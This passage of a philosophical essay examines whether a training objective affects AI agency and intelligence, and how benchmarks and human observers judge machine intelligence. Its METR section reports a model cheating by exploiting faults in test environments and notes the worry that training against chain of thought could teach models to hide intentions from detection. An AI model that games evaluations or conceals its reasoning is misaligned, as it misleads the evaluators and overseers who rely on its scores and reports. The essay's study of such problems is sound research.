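The kind of objective may also affect whether a system is an agent, something that acts in pursuit of goals. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that artificial systems that learn from rewards meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Such a system learns to act in ways that bring more reward over time, and its actions affect the situations it faces next. In pretraining, a prediction has no such effect, because the next word of the training text is the same whatever the network predicts.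 Butlin also argues that systems that use a model of their surroundings to look ahead can do something we could reasonably call acting for reasons.

If he is right, how demanding an objective is and how closely it is connected to agency are separate matters. A network trained by reward to balance a pole on a moving cart has a trivial objective in the sense used here, since a very simple controller can do the job. Yet it may be a minimal agent, while the text model, whose objective is far harder, may not be. Post-training on rewards moves a language model closer to agency, particularly if the model has to carry out a task in many steps and deal with the results of each.

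It is less clear that an agent must actually have learned from rewards. Suppose a random number generator produced an exact copy of the pole-balancing network. The copy would correct the pole's movements just as well, and one could connect it to the same learning procedure. It would be strange if the copy became an agent only after its first reward.

Enactivists, who think minds arise from the way living things sustain themselves, would say that neither network has goals of its own. A bacterium swims towards sugar without anyone assigning it that goal, and sugar is good for it because it must keep rebuilding itself or die. In a 2009 paper, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde argued that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be a source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by norms from its own organisation. The pole-balancing network gets its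 norm from the engineers who chose the reward, and nothing happens to it if the pole falls.

On this view, changing the training objective wouldn't make an ordinary network an agent, so the text model does no better than the constant model. But Swampman would seem to qualify at once, because he has to eat and breathe to stay alive. The requirement differs from teleosemantics because it concerns how a system is organised now, though both count against the chance file.

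Critics can reply that the bacterium didn't choose its goals either, since evolution gave it a body that needs sugar. People also adopt goals that have nothing to do with staying alive, and some die for them. An enactivist can answer that such goals grow out of a life in which things already matter to the person. This explains where human goals come from, but it doesn't show that every possible agent must get its goals the same way.

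### Why present dispositions might be enough

Many philosophers think that a system's current dispositions settle whether it has a mind. Interpretationists, for example, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it makes good sense of its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein apply this idea to language models and ask whether their outputs are stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of goals. They find the models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Whatever the answer, it must be the same for the trained file and the chance file.

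The best argument that a finished system's history doesn't matter is that it has no further effect once the weights are in place. If an engineer wants to know why a copy of Othello-GPT made an illegal move, she examines its activations. Learning that its weights came from a random number generator wouldn't help her. A teleosemanticist can answer that history explains why the network's states match the board. This is true, but it only explains how the trained network got its ability, and a copy with the same weights produced by chance has that ability too.

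It is also unclear which history counts. To save space, some storage systems keep only one copy of identical files and point both names to it. If an engineer stored both files on such a system and it kept the trained copy, anyone who opened the chance file would be running weights that training had produced. A strict historical theory would imply that the chance file's states gained content when the system deleted the duplicate. If the system had kept the other copy, the theory would imply that the trained file's states lost their content. A defender can accept this, as Millikan accepted that an accidental double has no heart, but it is hard to believe that deleting a duplicate changed anything about the files' intelligence.

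### From content to intelligence

The chance file tests whether some history matters, but the objective is only one part of a history. To test the objective itself, suppose that Shanahan's imaginary raters, who train a network from scratch using only rewards, reward only true statements and arrive at exactly the same weights. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the states of this rewarded file could be about uranium, while the trained file's states might be about nothing outside language, except perhaps in special domains such as games. If so, the two files would differ in content, despite having identical weights, because their objectives differed.

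This makes the objective part of what gives a state its content. To say that the objective is also part of what makes a system intelligent, one has to add that intelligence requires content. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim this, and stress that a system can have states with content without having a mind. Grzankowski comes closer, because he thinks what a state means should influence what an intelligent system does, and he uses an account on which learning gives states their meaning. Anyone who treats both claims as strict requirements has to say that the chance file isn't intelligent, even if it can solve problems that nobody has solved before.

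Getting from agency to intelligence requires a similar step. The table shows what each position alone implies about the objective, except in the second row, which adds a further premise.

| Position | Does content depend on the objective? | Does agency? | Does intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleosemantics | Yes | Not settled | Not settled |
| Teleosemantics, if intelligence requires content | Yes | Not settled | Yes |
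| Butlin on learning from rewards | Not settled | Yes, if the learning itself is essential | Not settled |
| Enactivism | Not settled | No, it depends on self-maintenance | Not settled |
| Present dispositions are enough | No | No | No |

Richardson and colleagues hold that intelligence is the activity of trying, failing and revising. Whether a system's history matters on this view depends on whether its training counts as part of that activity. If it does, the trained file has a long record of corrections and the chance file has none. If only what a system does while working on a problem counts, the two files are equal, since both would produce the same attempts and revisions.

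The second reading fits better with how we treat people. If we learned that a colleague had come into existence in a swamp last week, we might doubt that she remembered her childhood or had ever met her parents. But if she kept finding errors in our proofs, we would have no reason to stop asking her to check them.

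## How the objective changes what behaviour proves

The trained file and the chance file have the same abilities, but evidential dependence can still apply to both. If the trained file gets a perfect exam score and we then learn that its training data included the answer key, we should become less confident that it can reason about the subject. If we know the files are identical, we should also become less confident about the chance file, even though nobody trained it.

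### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much confidence to lose. Call a system a reasoner if it works out its answers, and a non-reasoner if it relies on stored answers or surface patterns. Suppose that before the test we think a system is equally likely to be either. With even odds, the rule simplifies to

P(reasoner | pass) = P(pass | reasoner) / [P(pass | reasoner) + P(pass | non-reasoner)]

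If we think a system is 50% likely to be a reasoner, and reasoners pass a test with probability 0.9 and non-reasoners with probability 0.1, a pass raises our confidence that the system is a reasoner to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90. If training on the test raises a non-reasoner's chance of passing to 0.8, a pass raises our confidence only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53.

This is still above 0.5, so the pass remains slight evidence of reasoning. Someone who was already 90 percent confident, perhaps after watching the system solve other problems, would end up at about 91 percent. Training on the test makes a pass much weaker evidence of the ability, but it isn't a reason to think the ability is missing.

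A failure can become more informative. If the same training raises a reasoner's chance of passing to 0.99, a failure leaves our confidence that the system is a reasoner at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.2), or about 0.05. Without the training, a failure would leave it at 0.10.

Knowing the objective may also change our estimate, before any testing, of whether a model reasons. We should think the constant model unlikely to be a reasoner, because nothing in its training would have taught it to reason, but that conclusion relies on causal dependence.

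### Training for the kind of question

A test can lose much of its value even if none of its questions leak. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied how developers use what they know about a test when they choose training data. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer material to pretraining because popular tests use that format. The researchers call this training on the test task and don't consider it misconduct.

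"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 pretrained models of 70 million to 70 billion weights, split into those trained before and after November 2023. With the same amount of pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The gap fell to about half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. They also recreated the gap by giving the extra training to copies of the older models, which then beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K.

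Leaked answers could have explained part of the original gap, so the researchers changed the format of two other tests, HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (grade-school questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles). These tests normally score a model by which answer it rates most probable as a continuation of the question. In the new version, the prompt listed all four answers and the model had to pick one. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

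| Test | Usual format | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models were probably better at multiple choice rather than more familiar with the questions, because a memorised answer should help in either format. MMLU showed the reverse pattern, since the gap nearly vanished when the researchers stopped using multiple choice. They also note that small models are strongly biased towards answering "A", so such a model might have learned many of the answers and still score much like the constant model.

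A low score can therefore also be poor evidence of a model's ability. On MMLU, the older models scored close to chance until their pretraining used about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and then improved quickly, a pattern people often call the emergence of a new ability. After the models trained on 64,000 practice questions, the improvement began at about 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 23 times fewer. At least some of the smaller models' failures came from a lack of practice with the task.

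Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same preparation before a comparison. They point to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it became common. However, the researchers acknowledge that suitable data may be expensive or unavailable, so equal preparation isn't always practical.

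Equal scores after preparation are also hard to interpret. Working through 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches some mathematics as well as the format. If so, the newer models really were better at school mathematics before the extra training, but this would be poor evidence that they were better at learning or reasoning in general.

### Training on the answers

SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, shows what can happen when the answers are public. It contains 500 problems that people reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the code from before the fix and a description of the problem. Its solution counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see.

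OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of the company's earlier models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution and rejected others that worked.
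- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1 percent had various other problems.

OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so one can't assume that the remaining 362 are equally flawed. But the flawed problems among those it chose make up about 82 of the 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score just under 84 percent, and the best reported score was already 80.9 percent.

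GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a setting with a specific name that the description didn't give, but the model's written reasoning included the name and the version of the software that introduced it. OpenAI then checked versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for signs that they had seen the problems before. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

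On a flawed problem, a pass can be better evidence that a model has seen the fix than that it is skilled. Suppose a good programmer who has never seen the fix would guess the required name one time in 50, while one who has seen it would remember the name half the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the programmer had seen the fix by 25. GPT-5.2 may still have been able to fix the fault on its own and needed its memory only for the name.

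OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of exposure. It also favours tests that experts write privately. Private questions make leaked answers less likely, but developers can still train a model on the same kind of question.

### Three scores for one model

Even when test questions are private and well designed, a model may find a way to score points without doing the task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

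METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
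| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. If it counts cheating as failure, it may underestimate a model that could have done the task properly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. Counting them as successes measures how well the model gets points, which may take considerable skill, but not the skill the tasks were meant to test.

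METR did not establish why the model cheated so often, and it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate. Training may be part of the reason. If developers reward a model whenever a program accepts its answer, they reinforce any method that satisfies the program, including ones they would have forbidden had they thought of them.

### The mimicry objection

The text model's objective was to reproduce what people write. People who are thinking hard write things like "wait, that can't be right", so a good predictor will write them too, whether or not it thinks. If a thinking system and an unthinking one would both produce such remarks with a probability of 0.9, the remarks should not change our confidence that the model thinks.

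Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) develop this objection in detail in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, though their subject is consciousness rather than intelligence. One of their examples is the viceroy butterfly, which evolved to look like the monarch, a butterfly that predators avoid because it is poisonous. The monarch's wing pattern is a sign of poison, but the viceroy has the pattern because of its effect on predators, so the pattern alone doesn't show whether the viceroy is poisonous.

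Schwitzgebel and Pober compare a language model's text to the viceroy butterfly's wings. When a person says "The capital of California is Sacramento", it normally indicates that they know it. A pretrained model produces the sentence because its training rewarded matching human text. They argue that if people had written something different, the model would answer differently even if the world were the same.

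This test separates language models from people less well than it might seem. A student who learned the capital from a textbook would also give a different answer if the textbook had said something else, and we still say that the student knows it. Schwitzgebel and Pober could reply that the student wants to say what is true, while pretraining rewards only matching the text. But that reply is a claim about what happens inside the network, which we can't settle from its training alone.

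They don't claim to have shown that language models lack consciousness. In a book draft, *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel compares the situation to a zoo whose keepers care only about displaying something that looks like a zebra. A visitor who knows this shouldn't assume the striped animal is a zebra, since it may be a painted mule, but shouldn't conclude that it's a mule either.

The objection is weaker when the question is whether a system has a particular ability. Schwitzgebel and Pober say that mimicry requires a gap between the visible sign and what it indicates, and for some abilities there is no gap. A machine that imitates a calculator well enough to get new sums right can do sums, and one that produces a correct new proof has proved something. A cheerful greeting does leave a gap, because a machine can give one without feeling cheerful. The objection remains strong when people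 treat one performance as a sign of something broader, such as a fluent explanation as a sign of understanding.

### Whether new tasks and internal evidence escape it

One reply is that a mimic can't copy an answer nobody has written. Schwitzgebel and Pober partly agree, because a demanding enough imitation may require the capacity being imitated. They point out that the obvious way to behave reliably for a long time as if one had a long-term memory is to have one.

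How well the reply works depends on how new the task is. If a non-reasoner has only a 0.1 chance of success on an unfamiliar task, a pass brings the probability that the system reasons back to 0.90. If the task is a familiar kind of problem with new numbers, the non-reasoner's chance might be 0.4, and a pass brings that probability only to about 0.69. Outsiders can rarely tell which case applies, because developers seldom publish all their training data. The cipher results in *Embers of Autoregression* also show that a model can have a general method and still do worse when the answer is an unlikely piece of text.

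Using many tests helps only if a system that can't reason would pass each one fairly independently of the others. If one pass raises our confidence that a system reasons from 0.5 to 0.69, three independent passes would raise it to about 0.92. But if the same memorised patterns would get a system through all three tests, the second and third passes add almost nothing. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), which proposes a way to assess AI consciousness, requires evidence from five different dimensions, partly because imitating one wouldn't automatically produce the others. However, human writing contains signs of many mental capacities, so a good enough imitation of it might produce those signs together. The paper acknowledges that it hasn't fully solved this problem.

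Evidence from inside the network avoids some of these difficulties. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) argues that because developers train language models to reproduce human behaviour, researchers have a particular reason to check whether a model's organisation supports the states that its behaviour seems to express. The pretraining loss depends only on the output, so it does not favour activations that look convincing to a researcher. When researchers changed the board stored in Othello-GPT, its moves changed to match, which imitation of a thinking player does not explain well.

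However, researchers still have to decide which mechanisms count as reasoning, and people disagree about that. Internal evidence also becomes less reliable if developers train against it. METR has a similar concern about chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. It approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, because such training could push a model to conceal its intentions. METR would be more worried if later models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection.

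So new tasks and internal evidence can both weaken the objection, but neither always does. A new task helps most when the ability in question is the ability to do that task. Internal evidence helps most when researchers can change the mechanism and predict what the system will do next, and when nobody has trained the system to pass the inspection.

### Abilities that nobody trained for

By the same logic, an ability is stronger evidence of reasoning if the objective didn't target it. Suppose a reasoner has a 0.3 chance of showing an untargeted ability, and a non-reasoner has a 0.02 chance. If the ability appears, our confidence that the system is a reasoner rises from 0.5 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.02), or about 0.94. This is higher than after the original test, even though most reasoners would lack the ability. If the ability doesn't appear, our confidence falls only to about 0.42.

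In an essay that appeared in YFile (2023), a York University news site, Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch considered what a language model could say that would be real evidence of feelings. They imagined a model that kept returning to its own feelings whatever the prompt, even when asked for advertising copy. People who write advertisements rarely discuss their own feelings in them, so imitation would be a poor explanation.

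Schwitzgebel and Pober make a similar contrast between robots and aliens. If aliens arrived in a spaceship and greeted us, we could reasonably assume they were conscious, because nobody would have designed their behaviour to resemble ours. A robot designed to imitate people might behave just as impressively and still leave us unsure whether it was conscious.

According to *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), psychologists who study animals already interpret an animal's test results in light of its evolution, development, earlier training and familiarity with the equipment. A crow that uses a stick to get food on its first attempt gives better evidence of problem-solving than one that does so after a hundred rewarded trials.

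It is harder to say what a language model's objective didn't target. GPT-3's training text contained many sums, so its arithmetic is weaker evidence than it would be in a network that had never seen one. The copies of GPT-2 that predicted chess moves better after training on complex automata are a clearer case because the automata contained no chess, but the effect was modest.

Surprising abilities can also turn up because people look for so many. If a non-reasoner has a 2 percent chance of showing each of 100 unrelated abilities, it has about an 87 percent chance of showing at least one. A researcher who reports only the successes could make almost any large network look clever. The evidence is much stronger if the researcher names the ability before running the test.

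## How people judge intelligence from behaviour

Most people judge how clever someone is by watching what the person does and forming an impression, rather than by applying Bayes' rule, and they judge machines the same way. If a man bets his savings on a horse and wins, people who judge the outcome will call him shrewd, while people who judge the plan will call him a lucky fool.

Kryven, Ullman and colleagues studied both kinds of judgement in *Plans or Outcomes* (2021) with the maze search task, in which people watch an agent look for a hidden goal in a maze and rate how intelligent it is. In their earlier experiments, reported in *Outcome or Strategy?* (2016), the agent was a cartoon mouse looking for a treat, and people rated it from 1 (less intelligent) to 5 (more intelligent). The mouse knew the layout of the maze but not where the treat was. Viewers saw the maze from above, with the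 squares the mouse hadn't yet seen in black.

### A good plan with an unlucky result

Kryven works through the maze below in her doctoral thesis, *Attributed Intelligence* (2018). The mouse starts in the top left corner, where it can see the top and left corridors. The treat is equally likely to be in any of the ten unseen squares, marked "?" or "T". Suppose it is at T.

| Start | seen | seen | seen | seen | seen |
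|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seen | wall | wall | ? | wall | wall |
| seen | wall | ? | ? | ? | wall |
| seen | wall | wall | ? | wall | wall |
| seen | T | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The mouse can go east along the top or south down the side. In Kryven's model of rational planning, nearby squares are worth more than distant ones, and each extra step multiplies a square's value by 0.7. The value of a route is then

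value = Σ 0.1 × 0.7^(d − 1)

where the sum covers the ten unseen squares, 0.1 is the chance that a square holds the treat, and d is the number of steps to that square by that route. East comes to 0.148 and south to 0.093, so a rational mouse goes east. On average it will reach the treat in 6.8 steps, compared with 8.2 for a mouse that goes south.

But with the treat at T, the mouse that goes east needs nine steps and the one that goes south needs only five. Going south is faster for only two of the ten squares, and the mouse couldn't have known the treat was in one of them. Kryven treats efficiency as the expected outcome on average, while the outcome itself varies from one search to the next. Someone who judges efficiency should rate the mouse that went east more highly, even though it took nearly twice as long.

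Real agents don't always choose the best option, so the model includes decision noise. The probability of an action a is

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ)

where Q is the value of an action, the sum covers all the available actions, and τ sets the amount of noise. A careful mouse with τ = 0.01 would go east in this maze 99.6 percent of the time, while a careless one with τ = 0.1 would do so about 63 percent of the time. An observer can run this calculation backwards. If careful and careless mice are equally common, seeing a mouse go east raises the probability that it is careful from 0.5 to 0.61. Seeing it go south lowers the probability to about 0.01.

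The full model also includes forgetting, which makes a mouse recheck places it has already seen, and hunches about where the treat is. A mouse with a strong hunch about T would go south and find the treat in five steps. Someone watching just one film could not distinguish this mouse from a careless one that got lucky. The researchers gave some mice correct hunches to produce lucky searches.

### Who judges the plan and who judges the outcome

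In the first 2016 experiment, 12 volunteers at a Canadian university gave mice that planned well a rating of 4.7 when the mice were lucky and 4.6 when they were unlucky. Mice that found the treat quickly on a hunch got only 3.9. The volunteers seem to have judged mainly by the plan.

The second experiment had 30 participants, recruited online. About half of the films stopped before the mouse found the treat. A statistical method for finding groups divided the participants into 19 who judged by strategy and 11 who judged by outcome. The table shows their average ratings.

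| What the film showed | Strategy group | Outcome group |
|---|---|---|
| Good plan, lucky result | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Good plan, unlucky result | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Correct hunch | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Good choice, film stops early | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Poor choice, film stops early | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Forgetful, inefficient mouse | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The method grouped people by how closely their ratings followed the quality of the plan, the length of the path and the number of squares the mouse revisited, so some of the contrast in the table is built in. What people wrote about their own judgements is better evidence that the groups are real. Two raters read these answers without using the statistics, and all eight people whom both raters classed as judging by outcome were also in the outcome group. Still, 11 people is a small group, and the strategy group's preference for good choices in the unfinished films was only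 about 0.3 on a five-point scale.

The 2021 paper reports three experiments in which people used both plans and outcomes to judge intelligence, and could judge a plan without seeing how it ended. The weight a person gave to each was correlated with cognitive reflection, the ability to check a tempting answer before accepting it. A well-known test question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Kryven and colleagues suggest that people judge plans when they have enough context and mental resources, and otherwise rely on the outcome.

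This explanation is plausible, because you can't see that going east was clever unless you work out the routes yourself. Kryven's thesis also found that people who were worse at planning routes through mazes were more likely to judge by outcome. But these findings are correlations, and people who judge by outcome aren't necessarily being lazy. The 2016 paper mentions that some viewers may have credited the lucky mouse with an invisible skill, such as a good sense of smell, which is probably how a real mouse would go straight to its food.

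### The goal that the observer assumes

People can't judge a plan without assuming a goal. Participants in Kryven's experiments were told in the instructions that the mouse wanted to reach the treat as quickly as possible. If the mouse had wanted to inspect the bottom corridor first, going south would have been the better plan.

People usually expect others to act efficiently and use this expectation to guess what others want. But for any series of moves, however foolish it looks, one can invent a goal that those moves serve perfectly. If you choose whichever goal makes the behaviour look most efficient, every agent will look efficient. To find out whether an agent plans well, you need information about its goal that doesn't come from the behaviour you are judging, such as the fact that mice like cheese.

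People readily attribute goals to things that move. Kryven describes a 1940s film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which a few geometric shapes move around. Viewers say that the large triangle is bullying the smaller shapes. She also describes an imaginary vehicle, proposed by Valentino Braitenberg, with two light sensors, each powering the motor on its own side. When light falls more strongly on one side, that side's motor runs faster and the vehicle turns away. It seems to dislike light, although it has no plan.

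Suppose someone watches the constant model and assumes that its goal is to print "A". Every one of its actions then matches what an ideal planner would do, and it always succeeds. It deserves the highest score for both plan and outcome, yet it does nothing clever. Comparing an agent with an ideal planner shows how close its choices are to the best ones, but not how hard the best ones were to find. The ideal planner has to weigh up ten squares and two routes in the maze, but it has nothing to work out when the goal is to print "A".

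Bayes' rule can correct this, as long as the observer considers the right alternatives. Suppose she thinks the system is equally likely to be a planner or a device that repeats a single move. Over a series of different mazes, the repeating device would soon make a bad move, and she could tell it from a planner. But if the task is to print "A", both would print it every time, so even a million correct outputs would leave the probability of a planner at 0.5.

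An observer who assumes a different goal will reach a different verdict. Someone who types in half a sonnet and thinks the constant model is trying to finish it will judge the model stupid. People can misjudge the text model in the same way. If you ask it "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with "What is the capital of Italy?", because such questions often come in lists. That is a reasonable prediction, even though it is useless as an answer. Two people could therefore agree about everything a network does and still disagree about how intelligently it behaves, because they assume it has different goals.

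### From good output to an intelligent system

The maze films show every step the mouse takes. People who use an AI system often see only its final output, so they have less chance to judge how the system produced it.

In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked 306 people to try a translation tool called TransLingo. The tool appeared to translate an English text into Chinese and back, so that English speakers could compare the result with the original, but the researchers had prepared all the texts in advance. Half of the comparison used simple stories and half used passages from the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Each text had an easy version, which an AI model had paraphrased to make it readable, and a faithful version, in which a researcher had restored some of the missing content. The table shows the average ratings on seven-point scales.

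| Text | Version | Quality of translation | Intelligence of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | Easy | 5.27 | 5.81 |
| Simple stories | Faithful | 5.85 | 6.21 |
| Marcus Aurelius | Easy | 5.21 | 5.64 |
| Marcus Aurelius | Faithful | 5.23 | 5.54 |

People who thought the translations were better also thought the system was more intelligent. In Mao and colleagues' statistical model, a quality rating one standard deviation higher went with an intelligence rating 0.77 standard deviations higher. The correlation is strong, but they say the model doesn't establish cause and effect. Participants gave both ratings in the same questionnaire, so someone who was already impressed by the tool might have rated everything about it generously.

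The questions about quality and intelligence also overlapped. One of the four intelligence items asked whether the system could provide "a useful and accurate translation", which is close to asking about quality again. The 0.77 therefore probably overstates how much people infer a broader intelligence from good output.

The comparison between versions doesn't settle the matter either, because the researchers tested the easy and faithful versions in different periods and didn't assign people to them at random. They did assign the texts at random within each period, and people who got Marcus Aurelius rated the system as less intelligent on average (about 5.6) than people who got the stories (about 6.0). The choice of text apparently affected the judgement, but the texts differed in so many ways that it's hard to know why.

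Participants rated the faithful version of the stories higher. For Marcus Aurelius, they rated the two versions about the same, even though the faithful one kept far more of the original wording. They could see the originals throughout. The most likely explanation is that comparing difficult prose, like comparing routes through a maze, takes effort and skill. If so, even people who want to judge by output can do so only as well as they understand it.

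### Attributed intelligence and trust

People usually call a chatbot intelligent without meaning that it has feelings. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to rate, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. The answers fell into two groups. The states the researchers call intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, averaged 59, while those they call experience, such as fear, pleasure and hope, averaged 12.

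The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their minds. The advice actually came from people in an earlier study and was right 62 percent of the time, about as often as the participants. When it contradicted their answer, participants switched 58 percent of the time.

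People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT followed its advice more often. The regression coefficient was 0.31 (95 percent interval 0.15 to 0.46), so ten more points of attributed intelligence went with roughly three more percentage points of switching. The coefficient for attributed experience was negative, at −1.04, but its interval nearly reached zero (−2.04 to −0.04). The two coefficients aren't directly comparable, because the analysis also let the effect of each attribution depend on the other. Colombatto and colleagues describe the link with intelligence as strong and the link with experience as weak, and suggest that people may expect a system with emotions to be more biased or unpredictable.

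This study is correlational too, since nobody changed how intelligent ChatGPT seemed and then measured the effect on trust. The opposite relation with experience counts against the simple explanation that some people think highly of ChatGPT in every respect, and so both praise it and follow its advice. The result may also depend on the task. Believing that ChatGPT can feel emotion might increase people's trust in its advice about a divorce more than their trust in its answer about the population of Colombia.

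The intelligence that participants attributed to ChatGPT was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the advice they received. The correlation was 0.05 overall and 0.06 among those who gave their ratings after receiving the advice. Participants had little chance to correct their impressions, because the task was short and most of the advice agreed with what they already thought. Many chatbot users are in a similar position, since people often ask about things they can't easily check. They may rely on a system because they think it is intelligent, without having learned from its answers whether it is.

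### What people expect a system to do next

When people judge a system intelligent, they usually have some expectation about what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured these expectations in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The researchers use the term "human generalisation function" for the rule that connects what people have seen to what they then expect. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks.

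For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers had to train a program to predict which pairs would change people's estimates in order to find enough of them. A correct answer about physics might raise people's expectations for elementary mathematics but not for Japanese literature. This suggests that people don't treat a single success as a sign of general intelligence, though a long conversation might create a broader impression.

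The way people generalise can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. Suppose there are 100 questions of each of the three types. A user who sees that the first model can do only arithmetic will give it the 100 arithmetic questions, and it will get them all right. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all 300 questions, and it will get 100 wrong.

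The user's inference would be sensible about a person, because students learn single-variable calculus first, but a language model's abilities needn't come in that order. For example, OpenAI's o1 generally decoded the common 13-letter cipher better than the rare 12-letter one, whereas anyone who saw it succeed with the first would expect it to do equally well with the second. The training objective helps determine where such ordinary expectations fail, so it affects people's judgements even when they know nothing about it.

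The researchers used their data to estimate how well different models would perform on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models did better when mistakes had minor consequences. When the consequences were serious, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones, because a few good answers made people too confident in them. These results are from 2024, and the models studied are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't mean they make them where people expect.

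The performance that the researchers care about is

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

where h is the share of the work given to model f that consists of question x, and t is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The constant model could do extremely well by this standard. After seeing it respond to a few questions, most people would correctly expect "A" every time. If they then used it only when they wanted an "A", it would score a perfect 1. The measure reflects how well people know when to use a system, and they may know this best when the system can do almost nothing.

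## How knowing about the training changes people's judgements

Learning how a machine works can change how intelligent it seems, even if its behaviour stays the same. Alan Turing made this point in "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. "Training" here means the observer's education, not the machine's. Turing thought we are hardly tempted to call a machine intelligent if we can explain and predict what it does. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes his conclusion that two people could disagree about the same machine because one of them had found out its rules.

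Turing described an experiment in which a judge plays chess against two opponents, a person and a "paper machine", which is someone who chooses moves by following written instructions. He had tried something similar, and he reported that the judge may find it hard to tell the opponents apart. He also wrote that playing a paper machine feels like a battle of wits with something alive. Someone who had read the instructions would presumably feel this much less.

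However, knowing a machine's training objective isn't the same as knowing its rules. If you learn that engineers trained the constant model to print "A", you can predict everything it will do, but learning that they trained the text model to predict the next token doesn't tell you how it will finish a sonnet or whether it can solve a puzzle. By Turing's standard, learning the text model's objective should do little to remove the temptation to see it as intelligent. But it might remove that temptation anyway, because "it just predicts the next word" sounds like a full explanation even to someone who can't predict the model's answers.

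Turing expected learning machines to be especially surprising. Critics said a computer could only do what its programmers had ordered. He answered that a teacher should be as pleased to be surprised by a learning machine as by a pupil who did something nobody had taught. If a program led a machine to do something interesting that he hadn't anticipated, he was inclined to say the machine had originated it. He also expected the teacher to know little about what was happening inside the machine. This describes modern training well, since engineers choose an objective without knowing exactly what the finished network will be able to do.

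### Intelligence as something observers respond to

Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot argues that he meant what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept. Colour is a common example. On this kind of account, a thing is red if it looks red to people with normal sight in normal light. Their response is part of what "red" means, not just evidence that the thing is red.

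For intelligence, the normal conditions are those of Turing's conversation test, which he called the imitation game and whose judge he called the interrogator. Proudfoot's version of the criterion is roughly this:

a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game on any topic

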